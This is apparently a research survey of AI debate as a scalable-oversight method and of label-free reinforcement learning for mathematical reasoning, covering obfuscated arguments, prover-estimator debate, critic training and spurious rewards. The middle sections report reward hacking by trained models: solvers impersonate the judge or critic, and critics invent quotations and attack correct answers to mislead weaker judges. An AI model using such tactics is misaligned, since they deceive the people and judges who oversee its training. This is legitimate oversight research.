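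The proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. One example is counting primes. Suppose Alice says that there are 19 primes below 64, when there are 18. She has to split the range in half and give a count for each half. For the counts to add up to 19, at least one must be false. Bob points to the false one, and Alice has to split that half in the same way. After six splits she is claiming that a single number is prime, say 57, and the judge only has to check that number (57 is 3 × 19). For a range of a billion numbers, the debate would take about 30 splits.

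More generally, Alice's answer to question q is right if she has an opening statement x₀ such that, whatever Bob replies, she has a further reply, and so on until the judge H accepts:

$$\exists x_0\, \forall x_1\, \exists x_2 \cdots\ H(q, x_0, x_1, x_2, \dots)$$

If the debate can grow with the size of the question, perfect play can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, even if it takes an enormous amount of time. A judge who only checks proposed solutions can settle only problems in NP, whose solutions are quick to check. Irving and colleagues present this as an analogy because it assumes debaters with unlimited computing power.

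The experiment in "AI Safety via Debate" used images of handwritten digits. A judge that saw six randomly chosen pixels named the right digit 59.4% of the time. When an honest debater and a liar took turns choosing the pixels, the honest one won 88.9% of the time. That fell to 74.4% when the liar didn't have to commit to a false digit in advance. However, neither debater could lie about a pixel, so everything the judge saw was true.

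*AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence for the central claim in language models too. The researchers recorded four models' opinions on subjective questions, then had the models debate those questions. The models were more persuasive when they defended positions they already held. But given a choice, they tended to pick the side that the judge seemed likely to favour, and when debaters spoke in turn, the second speaker had a significant advantage.

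### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

Bob wins the debate about primes because he can work out which half is wrong. Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* describes what happens when he can't, a problem they call obfuscated arguments. Suppose Alice offers an argument with 100 steps, one of which is false, and neither debater can tell which. Bob has to guess which step to challenge, and 99% of the time he picks one that holds up and Alice wins. The judge can't reject all such arguments, because a sound argument with 100 steps looks the same.

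*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) describes debates that an honest side can win with limited computing power, but the debaters must write out the entire argument in a form that a human can judge. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that this written argument can be far too long to produce, even when the model's own calculation is short.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, change what the opponent has to do:

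1. The prover breaks the question into subclaims.
2. The estimator gives each subclaim a probability of being true.
3. The prover picks a subclaim and says whether its probability is too high or too low.
4. The debate continues on that subclaim, until it reaches something a human can judge.

The estimator no longer has to find the flaw. In the example, it can give each of the 100 steps a probability of 99%. These estimates are fair, so the prover can't reliably show that any of them is too low. If n steps must all be true and each has a probability of at least 1 − δ, the conclusion is only guaranteed a probability of at least 1 − nδ. With 100 steps and δ = 1%, that lower bound is zero, so the argument fails.

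A correct argument that depends on 100 uncertain steps fails too, so an honest prover can win only by finding a stable argument, one whose conclusion barely changes when the probabilities of its subclaims change slightly. Even without stability, the estimator is guaranteed to beat a dishonest prover on average, using roughly as much computing power as the prover. When no stable argument exists, the protocol rejects a true answer, which is safer than accepting a false one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues corrected their main theorem after three of them found an error in the original definition of stability.

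This answers the objection well in theory, but the proof assumes that the prover's strategy is fixed before the estimator adapts to it. In self-play, both keep changing. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou trained language models on the protocol and report misaligned incentives, even though they had carefully matched the rewards to the theory's assumptions.

### Learning to persuade with and without an opponent

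In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) produced the first evidence that training models to win debates can make the judge more accurate. For each multiple-choice question about a short story, two copies of Llama-3-8B read the story and defended opposite answers, one of them correct. The judge, a version of GPT-4 Turbo fine-tuned on human verdicts, saw only the parts of the story that the debaters quoted. Each debater's reward was the judge's confidence in its answer, so training the debaters did not require labels showing which answer was correct.

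Training raised a debater's win rate against the other versions from 31% to 67%, and the judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points. The researchers also trained a "consultant", which argues for an assigned answer without an opponent. It also became more convincing, but the judge did not become more accurate.

After training, the debater quoted 96% more words from the story than before, while the consultant quoted less and repeated itself. The correlation between success with the training judge and success with an untrained GPT-4o judge was 0.98 for debaters but 0.51 for consultants, so consultants seem to have learned what worked on the training judge in particular.

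It is less clear that the debaters refuted each other. Averaged over all stages of training, the judge's accuracy depended on what it could read:

| What the judge reads | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| A consultant for one side | 68 |
| A consultant for each side, scored separately | 72 |
| A consultant for each side, read together | 75 |
| A debate | 77 |

Most of the benefit came from having evidence for both sides. Single-round debates, in which neither side could reply to the other, were as useful as two-round debates. The experiment couldn't show whether debate makes a model answer more accurately, because the researchers assigned the answers.

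### Debate as a reward for solving mathematics problems

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) directly tested whether an opposing debater keeps the judge accurate. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model's verdict supplies the reward. The policy was a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, whose weights stayed fixed. The problems resembled those in the AIME competition. The judge could solve 66.7% of the held-out problems by itself. The policy started slightly below that but soon overtook the judge.

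The policy played two roles with the same weights. As solver, it wrote a solution. As critic, it read the solution and wrote a critique of at most 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run. Both could reason privately first. The judge read the problem, the solution and the critique, and decided eight separate times whether the final answer was right. If k of the eight verdicts favoured the solver, the rewards were

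$$r_{\text{solver}} = \frac{k}{8}, \qquad r_{\text{critic}} = 1 - \frac{k}{8}$$

with penalties for bad formatting and for critiques that were too long. Six favourable verdicts, for example, earned the solver 0.75 and the critic 0.25. Because the two rewards always add up to 1, the critic can gain only at the solver's expense. For comparison, the researchers trained the same policy with the judge alone and with an answer key. They used correct answers only to measure the results of the first two methods.

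| Source of the reward | Training runs | Peak accuracy on held-out problems (%) | Accuracy after the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 3 | 72.6 | Falls |
| Judge with a critic | 4 | 74.7 | Stays close to the peak |
| Correct answers | 1 | 77.3 | Levels off |

Debate's peak was only 2.1 points higher than the lone judge's, which is 45% of the gap between the lone judge and the answer key. Kenton and colleagues calculate a 99.9% probability that debate's peak is really higher, but they acknowledge that this overstates the certainty because it treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

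The results after the peak matter more, because the run with the judge alone scores 72.6% only if it stops exactly at its peak. Finding that point requires some correct answers, as it does with majority voting. The stopping point matters much less with debate.

### How accurate the judge stayed

To follow the judge's accuracy through training, Kenton and colleagues used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC). It is 1 for perfect verdicts and 0 for verdicts that have nothing to do with correctness. If a is the policy's accuracy, s the share of all answers that the judge accepts, t the share of right answers it accepts and f its false-positive rate, then

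$$\text{MCC} = (t - f)\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{s(1-s)}}$$

A judge can have high accuracy while barely distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. Suppose 75 of 100 answers are right. One judge accepts 74 of the right answers and 24 of the wrong ones. Another accepts 60 of the right answers and 10 of the wrong ones. Both give 75 correct verdicts, but the first has a Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) of 0.08 and the second 0.38.

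With the judge alone, the MCC fell steadily while the reward rose. The solver had learned to add comments pretending to be the judge or the critic. About 90% of its responses did this when training was 30% complete, and nearly all did by 60%. It also used authoritative language and declared problems flawed. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

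Training with an answer key raised the reward much more on the training problems than on new ones. Training with the judge produced a much smaller difference, probably because tricks like these work on any problem. Kenton and colleagues conclude that learning to fool a judge generalises more easily than learning mathematics, so even a few problems that reward a trick could teach the model to use it everywhere.

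With a critic, the MCC stayed stable for much longer and the solver didn't develop the same tricks, although it still took shortcuts and sometimes called a problem flawed. Part of this stability could come from slower training, since the debate runs used a quarter of the usual learning rate and only about half of each batch trained the solver. A judge without a critic might also stay accurate for longer if the policy changed more slowly, and a run with the judge alone at the lower learning rate would be a useful check. Slower training doesn't easily explain debate's higher peak, though.

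### The critic hacks the judge too

The first debate runs had no word limit, and they failed. The critiques grew much longer, and the critic soon won on almost every problem because the judge was biased towards long responses. Brown-Cohen and Kenton report in a post, also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, that the solver's accuracy collapsed too. Kenton and colleagues think that players in debate training will probably hack the judge unless researchers restrict them.

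Even with the limits, the critic behaved badly. In some runs it was instructed to act as an "Honest Broker" and confirm correct solutions. It often did so early in training but rarely by the end, because it was rewarded only for rejections. It identified steps the solver had skipped, but it also quibbled about wording, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. At 150 words it became more aggressive and sometimes dominated the game, though the solver's accuracy remained stable.

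Brown-Cohen and Kenton argue that a dishonest critic is acceptable because only the solver's first answer matters once training is over. They compare the critic to a defence lawyer who argues the case whether or not the client is guilty. This is reasonable as long as false criticism lowers the judge's acceptance rate for wrong answers more than for right ones, because what the solver learns depends on the difference between the two rates.

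Suppose 80% of the answers are right, and a harsh critic leads the judge to accept only 20% of the right answers and 5% of the wrong ones. The judge's verdicts are then correct just 35% of the time, but a right answer receives 0.15 more reward on average than a wrong one. A lenient judge that accepts 95% of the right answers and 90% of the wrong ones is correct 78% of the time, but a right answer receives only 0.05 more. If the critic persuades the judge to reject every answer, right and wrong answers receive the same reward, and the solver learns nothing useful.

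The word limit seems to preserve enough of that difference, but it also stops the critic from explaining a subtle error properly. The limit is also hard to choose without some outside check. A critic that wins nearly every debate is an obvious warning sign, but in these experiments the researchers could also look for subtler problems by comparing answers with a key.

### Why a similar experiment looked worse

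Wells and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment at about the same time and got a less encouraging result. They also used mathematics problems, with Qwen3-30B-A3B Instruct as the policy and the weaker Llama 3.1 8B as the judge. The solver's accuracy rose more with debate than with the judge alone. But the judge got worse, increasingly rejecting right answers, because the critic learned to attack every solution in harsh, emotional language. In the longer debates, the critic first agreed that the solution looked correct, then attacked it in the final turn, when the solver could no longer reply.

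The solver could still improve because, as in the example of the harsh critic, right answers can keep an advantage over wrong ones even when the judge rejects most of them. However, the result comes from a single random seed, and the researchers put more work into the debate prompts than into the prompts for the judge alone.

Kenton and colleagues think the main difference is the starting point. The Qwen policy could already solve most of the problems, which they believe is why Wells and colleagues weakened it by limiting its reasoning to 768 tokens. With that limit, some of the gain in accuracy could have come from learning to reason more briefly. Kenton and colleagues also used harder problems and stronger models, and trained all the policy's weights.

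The word limit and the strength of the judge probably matter at least as much. Kenton and colleagues' own critic dominated the judge when it had no word limit, and the Llama judge was much weaker than Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. When Wells and colleagues used the Qwen model itself as the judge, the decline was slower and milder. In both experiments, a critic rewarded only for rejections learned to mislead the judge, so the results agree more than the papers' conclusions suggest.

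### Weaker judges and players told to mislead

Kenton and colleagues then weakened their judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than 50 words, which made it unlikely to solve the problems by itself. They compared three formats: the solution alone, the solution with a critique, and both followed by a rebuttal from the solver. The MCC was most stable and accuracy was highest with the rebuttal, and the solution alone did worst on both measures. Training on the weak judge with a rebuttal produced almost the same accuracy as training on the normal judge with a critique. Preliminary runs showed no benefit from adding a rebuttal for the normal judge.

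In the debates, the critic often invented quotations or falsely claimed that the solver had misread the problem. The solver used bold type, capital letters and accusations in its rebuttal. Yet the judge focused more on the mathematics than it did without a rebuttal, perhaps because the solver could correct the critic's false claims.

In another test, the researchers told the solver to give wrong answers. Its accuracy started much lower, and early on it sometimes revealed the instruction with remarks such as "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". Training soon overrode the instruction because solving the problem correctly was an easier way to win. Accuracy recovered to nearly its usual peak with or without a critic, and it again held up better afterward with debate.

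Kenton and colleagues also told the critic to push the weakened judge towards the wrong verdict. The critic kept inventing arithmetic errors throughout training, and the judge's verdicts got worse, but the solver still reached about the same peak accuracy. This is encouraging, though they acknowledge that an instruction in a prompt is much easier to override than a habit a model has already learned.

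### What did not work

Other changes failed to protect the judge. Showing it two solutions and asking for the better one led to faster hacking than showing it one. Making the solver write short numbered steps lowered the solver's peak accuracy, and its performance then fell quickly. Preliminary debates that allowed draws did no better than the judge alone. Debates with an untrained critic also did no better, and Kenton and colleagues conclude that the critic has to learn along with the solver.

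The researchers also gave the critic an answer key to see whether it could do better. It learned to tell right answers from wrong ones fairly well when its reward depended on its own verdict about a fixed set of solutions, but it improved only slowly when the reward depended on convincing the judge of the correct verdict. The obstacle therefore seems to be the judge, which may be too inconsistent or too reluctant to change its verdict.

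Gould and colleagues at Arcadia Alignment, a research group, reached a different conclusion in 2026 about whether the critic needs training. They imitated training by selecting among samples. For each question, a model wrote 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each, and a weaker model scored every pair. Selecting the best of n random draws favours high scores without changing any weights. If r is an answer's rank among N, with N the highest, the chance of selecting it is

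$$P(r) = \left(\frac{r}{N}\right)^n - \left(\frac{r-1}{N}\right)^n$$

With ten draws from 50 answers, the highest-scoring answer has an 18% chance of being selected, compared with 2% for a single draw. The researchers could apply this selection pressure to the solver, the critic or both.

Selecting solutions by the judge's score alone raised accuracy by 20 points on a set of visual puzzles but lowered it on programming problems. Adding a critique corrected the drop in programming accuracy and also helped on formal proofs. Selecting the strongest critiques made no measurable difference. Adding a rebuttal helped on the programming problems and puzzles but hurt on the proofs.

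These results come from only 28 questions and debaters that couldn't reason privately, so small effects would be hard to see. Best-of-n selection also treats each question separately, so it can't teach a solver to impersonate the judge on every question, the kind of habit Kenton and colleagues saw during training. An untrained critic may be good enough at first, but not after the solver has learned tricks that work on every question.

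### When the judge can use a critic

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) examines when a critic helps an untrained judge. A stronger model served as debater and a weaker one as judge. The tasks were programming problems and ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract visual puzzles. The critic could agree or disagree with the solution. In the control condition, the solver argued for its own answer without a critic.

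They measured judges by macro-F1, which averages how well a judge identifies right answers and how well it identifies wrong ones. They also reviewed the judges' correct verdicts to see how often the judges had checked the answer themselves.

| Debater and judge | Change in macro-F1 with a critic (points) | Judge checked for itself, without a critic (%) | With a critic (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 | 99 | 98 |
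| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 | 88 | 91 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | +15.7 | 100 | 100 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 | 82 | 31 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | −0.2 | 67 | 53 |

The critic helped in the first three pairs, though a simpler prompt for the judge reduced the gain in the first pair to 7.3 points. In those three pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge tested the critic's objections instead of just repeating them. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked less on its own once it had a critique to rely on.

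In all five pairs, the debater was better at checking answers than at producing them, so that advantage alone wasn't enough. A later update, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), added mathematics problems and described the requirement as a minimum level of ability in the judge. Five pairs are too few to establish a general rule, but the rule is easy to test before training on a sample of problems with known answers.

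Where debate helped, it mainly reduced how often the judge accepted wrong answers. The false-positive rate fell by 7 to 10 points, while the share of right answers that the judge rejected hardly changed. This is valuable for training because the policies that fooled lone judges did so through false positives. Nearly all of the improvement came from the first critique rather than from rebuttals.

These results seem to conflict with Kenton and colleagues' finding that a weaker judge benefits more from extra rounds. The results may differ because Elasky and colleagues tested debaters without further training, while Kenton and colleagues trained theirs for a particular judge. Kenton and colleagues' weaker judge was also a capable model limited in how much it could reason, so it could probably follow a correction that Qwen3-4B would miss.

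### Human judges and AI judges

Irving and colleagues intended humans to judge debates. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) compared human judges with weaker AI models in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They wrote pairs of true and false statements about little-known technologies, and two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated each pair. About half of the human judges began with a mistaken general belief about the topic.

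People's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after they read a debate. These percentages match 38 and 53 people out of 92, so the improvement was large, but 53 is not clearly better than the 46 expected from guessing. Accuracy did not improve when people read a single consultant's arguments, going from 51.3% to 48.8%. When the researchers combined several people's judgments after a debate and gave more weight to confident ones, the groups were right 65.3% of the time.

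AI judges gave mixed results. Without any instructions about what to believe, they performed as follows:

| Judge | Before the debate (%) | After the debate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9 | 90.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9 | 96.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8 | 91.3 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4 | 84.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3 | 79.0 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3 | 47.5 |

Only GPT-5.2's improvement and Gemma-3-4B's decline were statistically significant. The comparison with humans is not quite fair, because most of these models could already answer the questions correctly and had little room to improve.

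The researchers made the comparison more equal by telling half of the AI judges to hold the mistaken belief. Accuracy then rose from 50.3% to 60.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 53.8% to 60.9% for GPT-4o, so the paper's title overstates the contrast. But Claude Sonnet 4 didn't improve, and the accuracy of its mistaken judges fell from 13.1% to 8.1%. The instruction may partly explain this, since a model playing a sceptic might keep its answer to stay in character.

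Carro and colleagues also let panels of AI judges discuss the debate before deciding. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, a judge who alone had the right answer abandoned it 25.8% of the time, and a judge who alone had the wrong answer switched to the right one 17.7% of the time. In panels of different models, these rates were 18.7% and 25.8%. Discussion raised the accuracy of seven-judge panels from 58.3% to 64.3% when the models differed, but slightly lowered it when they were the same.

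## Do these loops produce new reasoning ability?

A model's pass@1 can rise because it more reliably gives correct answers it could already produce, because it formats its answers as the grading program requires, or because it can solve problems it couldn't solve before. Most gains from label-free training seem to come from greater reliability and better formatting. Much of the gain from training with an answer key may come from them too, so a fair test of peer judgement compares it with answer-key training under the same conditions.

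### Format, reliability and reach

Formatting is the easiest of these to check, because researchers can give the untrained model a better prompt and mark its answers more leniently. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting scores in several reinforcement learning papers with official or standardised evaluations of the same models. They argue that training should at least beat better prompting. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B scores much lower on MATH-500 with the official chat template than without it. Much of its apparent gain from training only restored the score it had reached without the template.

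Separating reliability from reach requires pass@k with a large k. Suppose a test has two problems, and the untrained model solves A in 60% of attempts and B in 5%. Training raises A to 95% but lowers B to 0.5%. Since pass@64 is 1 − (1 − p)⁶⁴ for a problem with success rate p, the scores are:

| Measure | Problem A (%) | Problem B (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass@1 before training | 60 | 5 | 32.5 |
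| Pass@1 after training | 95 | 0.5 | 47.8 |
| Pass@64 before training | 100 | 96.2 | 98.1 |
| Pass@64 after training | 100 | 27.4 | 63.7 |

The trained model is better when a user samples only one answer, but worse when the user can sample 64 answers and check them. A majority-vote reward could easily cause this, because the correct answer to problem B is rarely the most common one.

Training with an answer key can have a milder version of the same effect. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and correct answers. On MATH-500, pass@1 rose from 64.5% to 77.5%, while pass@64 fell from 94.0% to 91.0%. Formatting probably doesn't explain the fall, because they accepted any boxed expression that matched the right answer.

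Large values of k also make lucky guesses more likely. Sixteen random guesses at a four-option question include the right answer 99% of the time, so pass@16 means very little on a multiple-choice test. Even on open questions, a high pass@k doesn't guarantee valid reasoning, as *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) points out.

### What a closed loop can learn

There is a simple argument that a model can't learn anything about the world by training on its own output. Let W be some facts about the world, θ₀ the model's weights before training and θ₁ its weights afterwards. If the training uses only the model's own samples and random numbers, everything that θ₁ contains about W must have come through θ₀. Information theory then gives

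$$I(W;\theta_1) \le I(W;\theta_0)$$

where I measures how much one quantity reveals about another. A model that doesn't know when a town built its bridge can't find out by voting, criticising itself or holding a debate. When several models train together, the limit applies to what they know jointly, so one can still learn the date from another.

Mathematics is different because the question already determines the answer. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, express this as

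$$H(Y \mid X) = 0$$

meaning that no uncertainty about the answer Y remains once the question X is fixed. What the model may lack is the ability to work it out. The number 8,051, for example, has only two prime factors, 83 and 97. A model that can't see this at once could try divisors, confirm by multiplication that 83 × 97 = 8,051, and then train on the method that worked. It would gain no new fact about the world, but it could become much faster at factoring. Mao and colleagues describe this as making the same information easier to use.

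I find this reply convincing for mathematics, because the strict argument would also imply that an answer key adds no information, yet models clearly learn from one. But the reply depends on the checks being as reliable as multiplication is here, and votes often aren't.

### The generation–verification gap and sharpening

How much a model can gain from its own checking depends on the generation–verification gap, which Song, Zhang and colleagues defined in *Mind the Gap* (2024). Let π be the model's distribution of answers, π_w the same distribution after the model's own verification scores have filtered or reweighted it, and u(y) the true quality of answer y. The gap is

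$$\text{gap} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_w}[u(y)] - \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[u(y)]$$

Lu and colleagues' verifier gain is essentially this quantity when the verifier simply accepts or rejects. If a share a of the answers is right, and the verifier accepts a share t of the right answers and f of the wrong ones, then

$$\text{gap} = \frac{a(1-a)(t-f)}{at + (1-a)f}$$

With a = 0.4, t = 0.9 and f = 0.3, two-thirds of the accepted answers are right, a gap of about 27 points. If training taught the model to produce only answers like the accepted ones, and t and f stayed the same, a second round would raise accuracy from 67% to 86%. But f may rise, because the remaining wrong answers are the ones the verifier misses. Once f equals t, the gap is zero and checking no longer helps. Zhou's self-judging model came close to that point after two rounds.

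Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, describe a different possibility, which they call sharpening. They assume that a model often gives its best responses more probability than any others, even if it doesn't produce them reliably. Training can then concentrate probability on y\*(x), the response to question x that the original model considered most likely. A trained model π̂ is (ε, δ)-sharpened if

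$$\Pr_x\big[\hat\pi(y^*(x) \mid x) \ge 1-\delta\big] \ge 1-\varepsilon$$

For example, a model is (0.05, 0.1)-sharpened if it gives the original model's most likely response with at least 90% probability on at least 95% of questions. That response doesn't have to be correct, so sharpening improves accuracy only on questions where it is. Majority voting works similarly, but it favours the most common final answer rather than the most likely full response. A critic can do better if it recognises a correct answer that the model rarely gives.

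But sharpening can also let a model solve new problems. According to *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026), a model's chance of solving a problem falls exponentially with the number of steps, so small improvements in each step can bring long problems within reach. If a problem takes 100 steps and the model gets each one right 90% of the time, it has less than a 1% chance of solving the problem once in 256 attempts. At 99% per step, it succeeds in about 37% of attempts. Because this improvement doesn't require the model to learn any new kind of step, the line between reliability and new ability is less sharp than much of the debate assumes.

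### Gains from random rewards

In 2025, a surprising experiment made many earlier results hard to interpret. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards that had little or nothing to do with correctness. Shao and colleagues reported these gains on MATH-500:

| What earned the reward | Gain in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
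| The majority answer | 27.1 |
| An answer known to be wrong | 24.1 |
| A random draw | 21.4 |
| The correct format | 13.8 |

One of TTRL's main results came from the same model on the same benchmark. On these figures, voting raised the score by only about 6 points more than random rewards did. The same rewards often failed to improve Llama 3 or OLMo 2. Shao and colleagues suggest that training amplified a useful habit the Qwen model already had, reasoning by writing code without running it. The share of its responses that did this rose from 65% to over 90%.

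They attribute the effect to GRPO's clipping. Suppose the clipping limit is 20%. Once a word's probability has risen by more than that, clipping blocks further increases but allows decreases, so random rewards lower it on average. Once it has fallen by more than 20%, random rewards raise it on average. A word that starts at 85% can't rise by 20%, so only the upward effect ever applies to it. Random rewards would therefore favour whatever the model was already likely to write.

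Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, cast doubt on clipping as the explanation. When they trained the same Qwen model, clipping affected at most 0.2% of the tokens, and accuracy often improved with clipping turned off. Without clipping, random rewards also raised accuracy from 65.6% to 76.6% in a Llama model that had learned from DeepSeek-R1, before the run became unstable.

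They propose that random rewards do less damage to stronger models. If n of G samples are correct, the correct ones lose a total advantage of n(G − n)/G on average. With 16 samples, the loss is 4 when eight are correct and 1.75 when 14 are. But the loss is also 1.75 when only two are correct, and it always equals the entire advantage that an answer key would give the correct samples. The formula may explain why strong models are more stable, but not why they improve.

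### Memorised benchmarks

Wu, Zhang and colleagues proposed a simpler explanation for the Qwen results, which is that the model had seen the test problems during training. When given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word 54.6% of the time and gave the correct answer 53.6% of the time. The figures for Llama-3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a more recent set of problems, Qwen completed none of the questions and answered only 2% correctly.

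The researchers then generated new arithmetic problems with five or ten steps. Rewarding correct answers steadily improved performance, and the Qwen model eventually exceeded the best of 16 attempts by its untrained version. Random rewards gave no reliable improvement, and rewarding wrong answers quickly ruined performance. This is strong evidence that memorisation inflated the MATH-500 gains. The same concern applies to the voting results, since much of the evidence for TTRL comes from Qwen2.5 models on older benchmarks.

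The studies that followed in 2026 disagree about how far this explanation goes. Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked inside Qwen2.5 and traced the effect to a group of middle layers that trigger the retrieval of memorised solutions. Mao and colleagues, however, found gains on newly generated problems. They trained versions of OLMo 2 saved at different points in its pretraining, and averaged the gains over several runs:

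| Saved version of OLMo 2 | Accuracy before (%) | Gain with correct rewards (points) | Gain with random rewards (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late in general pretraining | 2.5 | 79.5 | 4.3 |
| Shortly into training on curated, task-focused data | 13.5 | Not comparable here | 26.8 |

The average gain of 26.8 points came mainly from four of eight runs, which finished between 59.0% and 77.5%. Across twelve versions from the curated stage, the average effect of random rewards ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8, and only three versions gained more than 10. Random rewards are therefore an unreliable training method. Identifying the successful runs also requires correct answers, so the averages are the fairer measure of what training achieved without those answers.

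In another test, Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random tokens. Accuracy on real problems still rose from 20.5% to 68.5% in the best of 32 runs when the prompt kept its instruction to solve a mathematics problem. Without that instruction, accuracy never exceeded 23%. Since the training contained no real mathematics problems, the model was probably learning to use skills it already had. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that the model may only have found a better way to produce its answers.

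*Checking the Checkers* considers the dispute unresolved because the studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models. Memorisation could explain the gains in some models and hidden skill in others. Either way, a gain over the untrained model doesn't show that the model learned anything from the votes or critiques, unless the same training with random rewards does clearly worse.

### Does an answer key extend ability?

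Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, asked the same question about RLVR. They compared trained models with their starting models on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the starting models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter starting model led by about 9 points with 128 attempts per problem.

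Guessing doesn't seem to explain this. The researchers read the starting model's solutions to 25 grade-school problems that it got right less than 5% of the time, and found at least one valid solution to 24 of them. They conclude that RLVR makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, but usually narrows the range of problems it can solve. Learning from a stronger model's solutions did extend that range.

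Chen, Zheng and colleagues replied that a model can gain new abilities even as the total number of problems it can solve falls. They tracked problems that the starting model had failed in all 256 attempts. The model became able to solve some of these early in training, but it lost the ability to solve a larger number of others. No single new success proves a new ability, because a model that solves a problem 0.2% of the time has a 60% chance of failing it 256 times in a row.

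Their training experiment is more persuasive. If a model solves a problem once in eight attempts, it will almost certainly solve it within 256, so more practice on that problem can't raise pass@256 much and can make the model's answers less varied. When the researchers trained only on problems where all eight samples were wrong, pass@256 rose above the starting model's on difficult benchmarks. Ordinary GRPO learns nothing when all the rewards are equal, so they gave every wrong answer a fixed reward of −1, which makes the sampled mistakes less likely and other answers more likely.

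A refined version of this method raised pass@256 on AIME 2025 from 53.3% to 63.3%, or three more problems out of 30. Pass@256 changed by no more than 0.4 points on the other three benchmarks. The method clearly prevents most of the losses, but the evidence that it adds new abilities is still weak.

Other work suggests better ways to measure new reasoning ability. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) compares whole pass@k curves and treats a gain as new capacity only if the trained model solves problems that the starting model could not solve with the same large number of samples. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) recommends also counting the problems that the starting model solved but the trained model does not.

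Peer judgement is harder on the problems most likely to extend a model's abilities, which are those where none of its samples is right. An answer key can mark all the samples wrong, but a majority vote would reward the most common mistake. A critic could avoid this only by recognising that every answer is wrong. Even on ordinary measures of accuracy, true answers did better than votes in Wilson and colleagues' comparison.

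### EVOL-RL and the value of variety

*Evolving Language Models without Labels* (Zhou, Liang and colleagues, 2025) introduces EVOL-RL, a method designed to keep the benefits of voting without losing rarer solutions. It groups responses by whether they match the majority answer, then gives more credit to reasoning that differs from the other responses.

To measure this, a separate program converts each response's reasoning into a list of numbers and compares the lists. If s̄ᵢ is response i's average similarity to the others in its group, and mᵢ is its similarity to the closest other response of any kind, its novelty is

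$$u_i = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}(\bar s_i + m_i)$$

The program rescales novelty within each group so that ũᵢ runs from 0 to 1. The reward is then

$$r_i = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if the answer is invalid} \\ 0.5 + 0.5\,\tilde u_i & \text{if it matches the majority} \\ -1 + 0.5\,\tilde u_i & \text{if it does not} \end{cases}$$

In EVOL-RL, a majority answer receives a reward between 0.5 and 1, and any other valid answer receives one between −1 and −0.5. EVOL-RL also adds a bonus for less predictable wording and uses a looser clipping limit, which lets rare successful responses gain probability faster.

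In the revised version of their paper, Zhou, Liang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on the MATH training problems without answers. Each cell gives pass@1 followed by pass@16:

| Benchmark | Untrained (%) | TTRL (%) | EVOL-RL (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 67.4 / 89.6 | 75.4 / 86.9 | 80.0 / 93.3 |
| AIME 2024 | 10.0 / 32.4 | 12.1 / 23.2 | 20.7 / 47.6 |
| AIME 2025 | 5.5 / 30.0 | 6.8 / 28.6 | 17.5 / 39.9 |
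| AMC | 39.3 / 75.2 | 42.5 / 75.2 | 51.4 / 80.3 |

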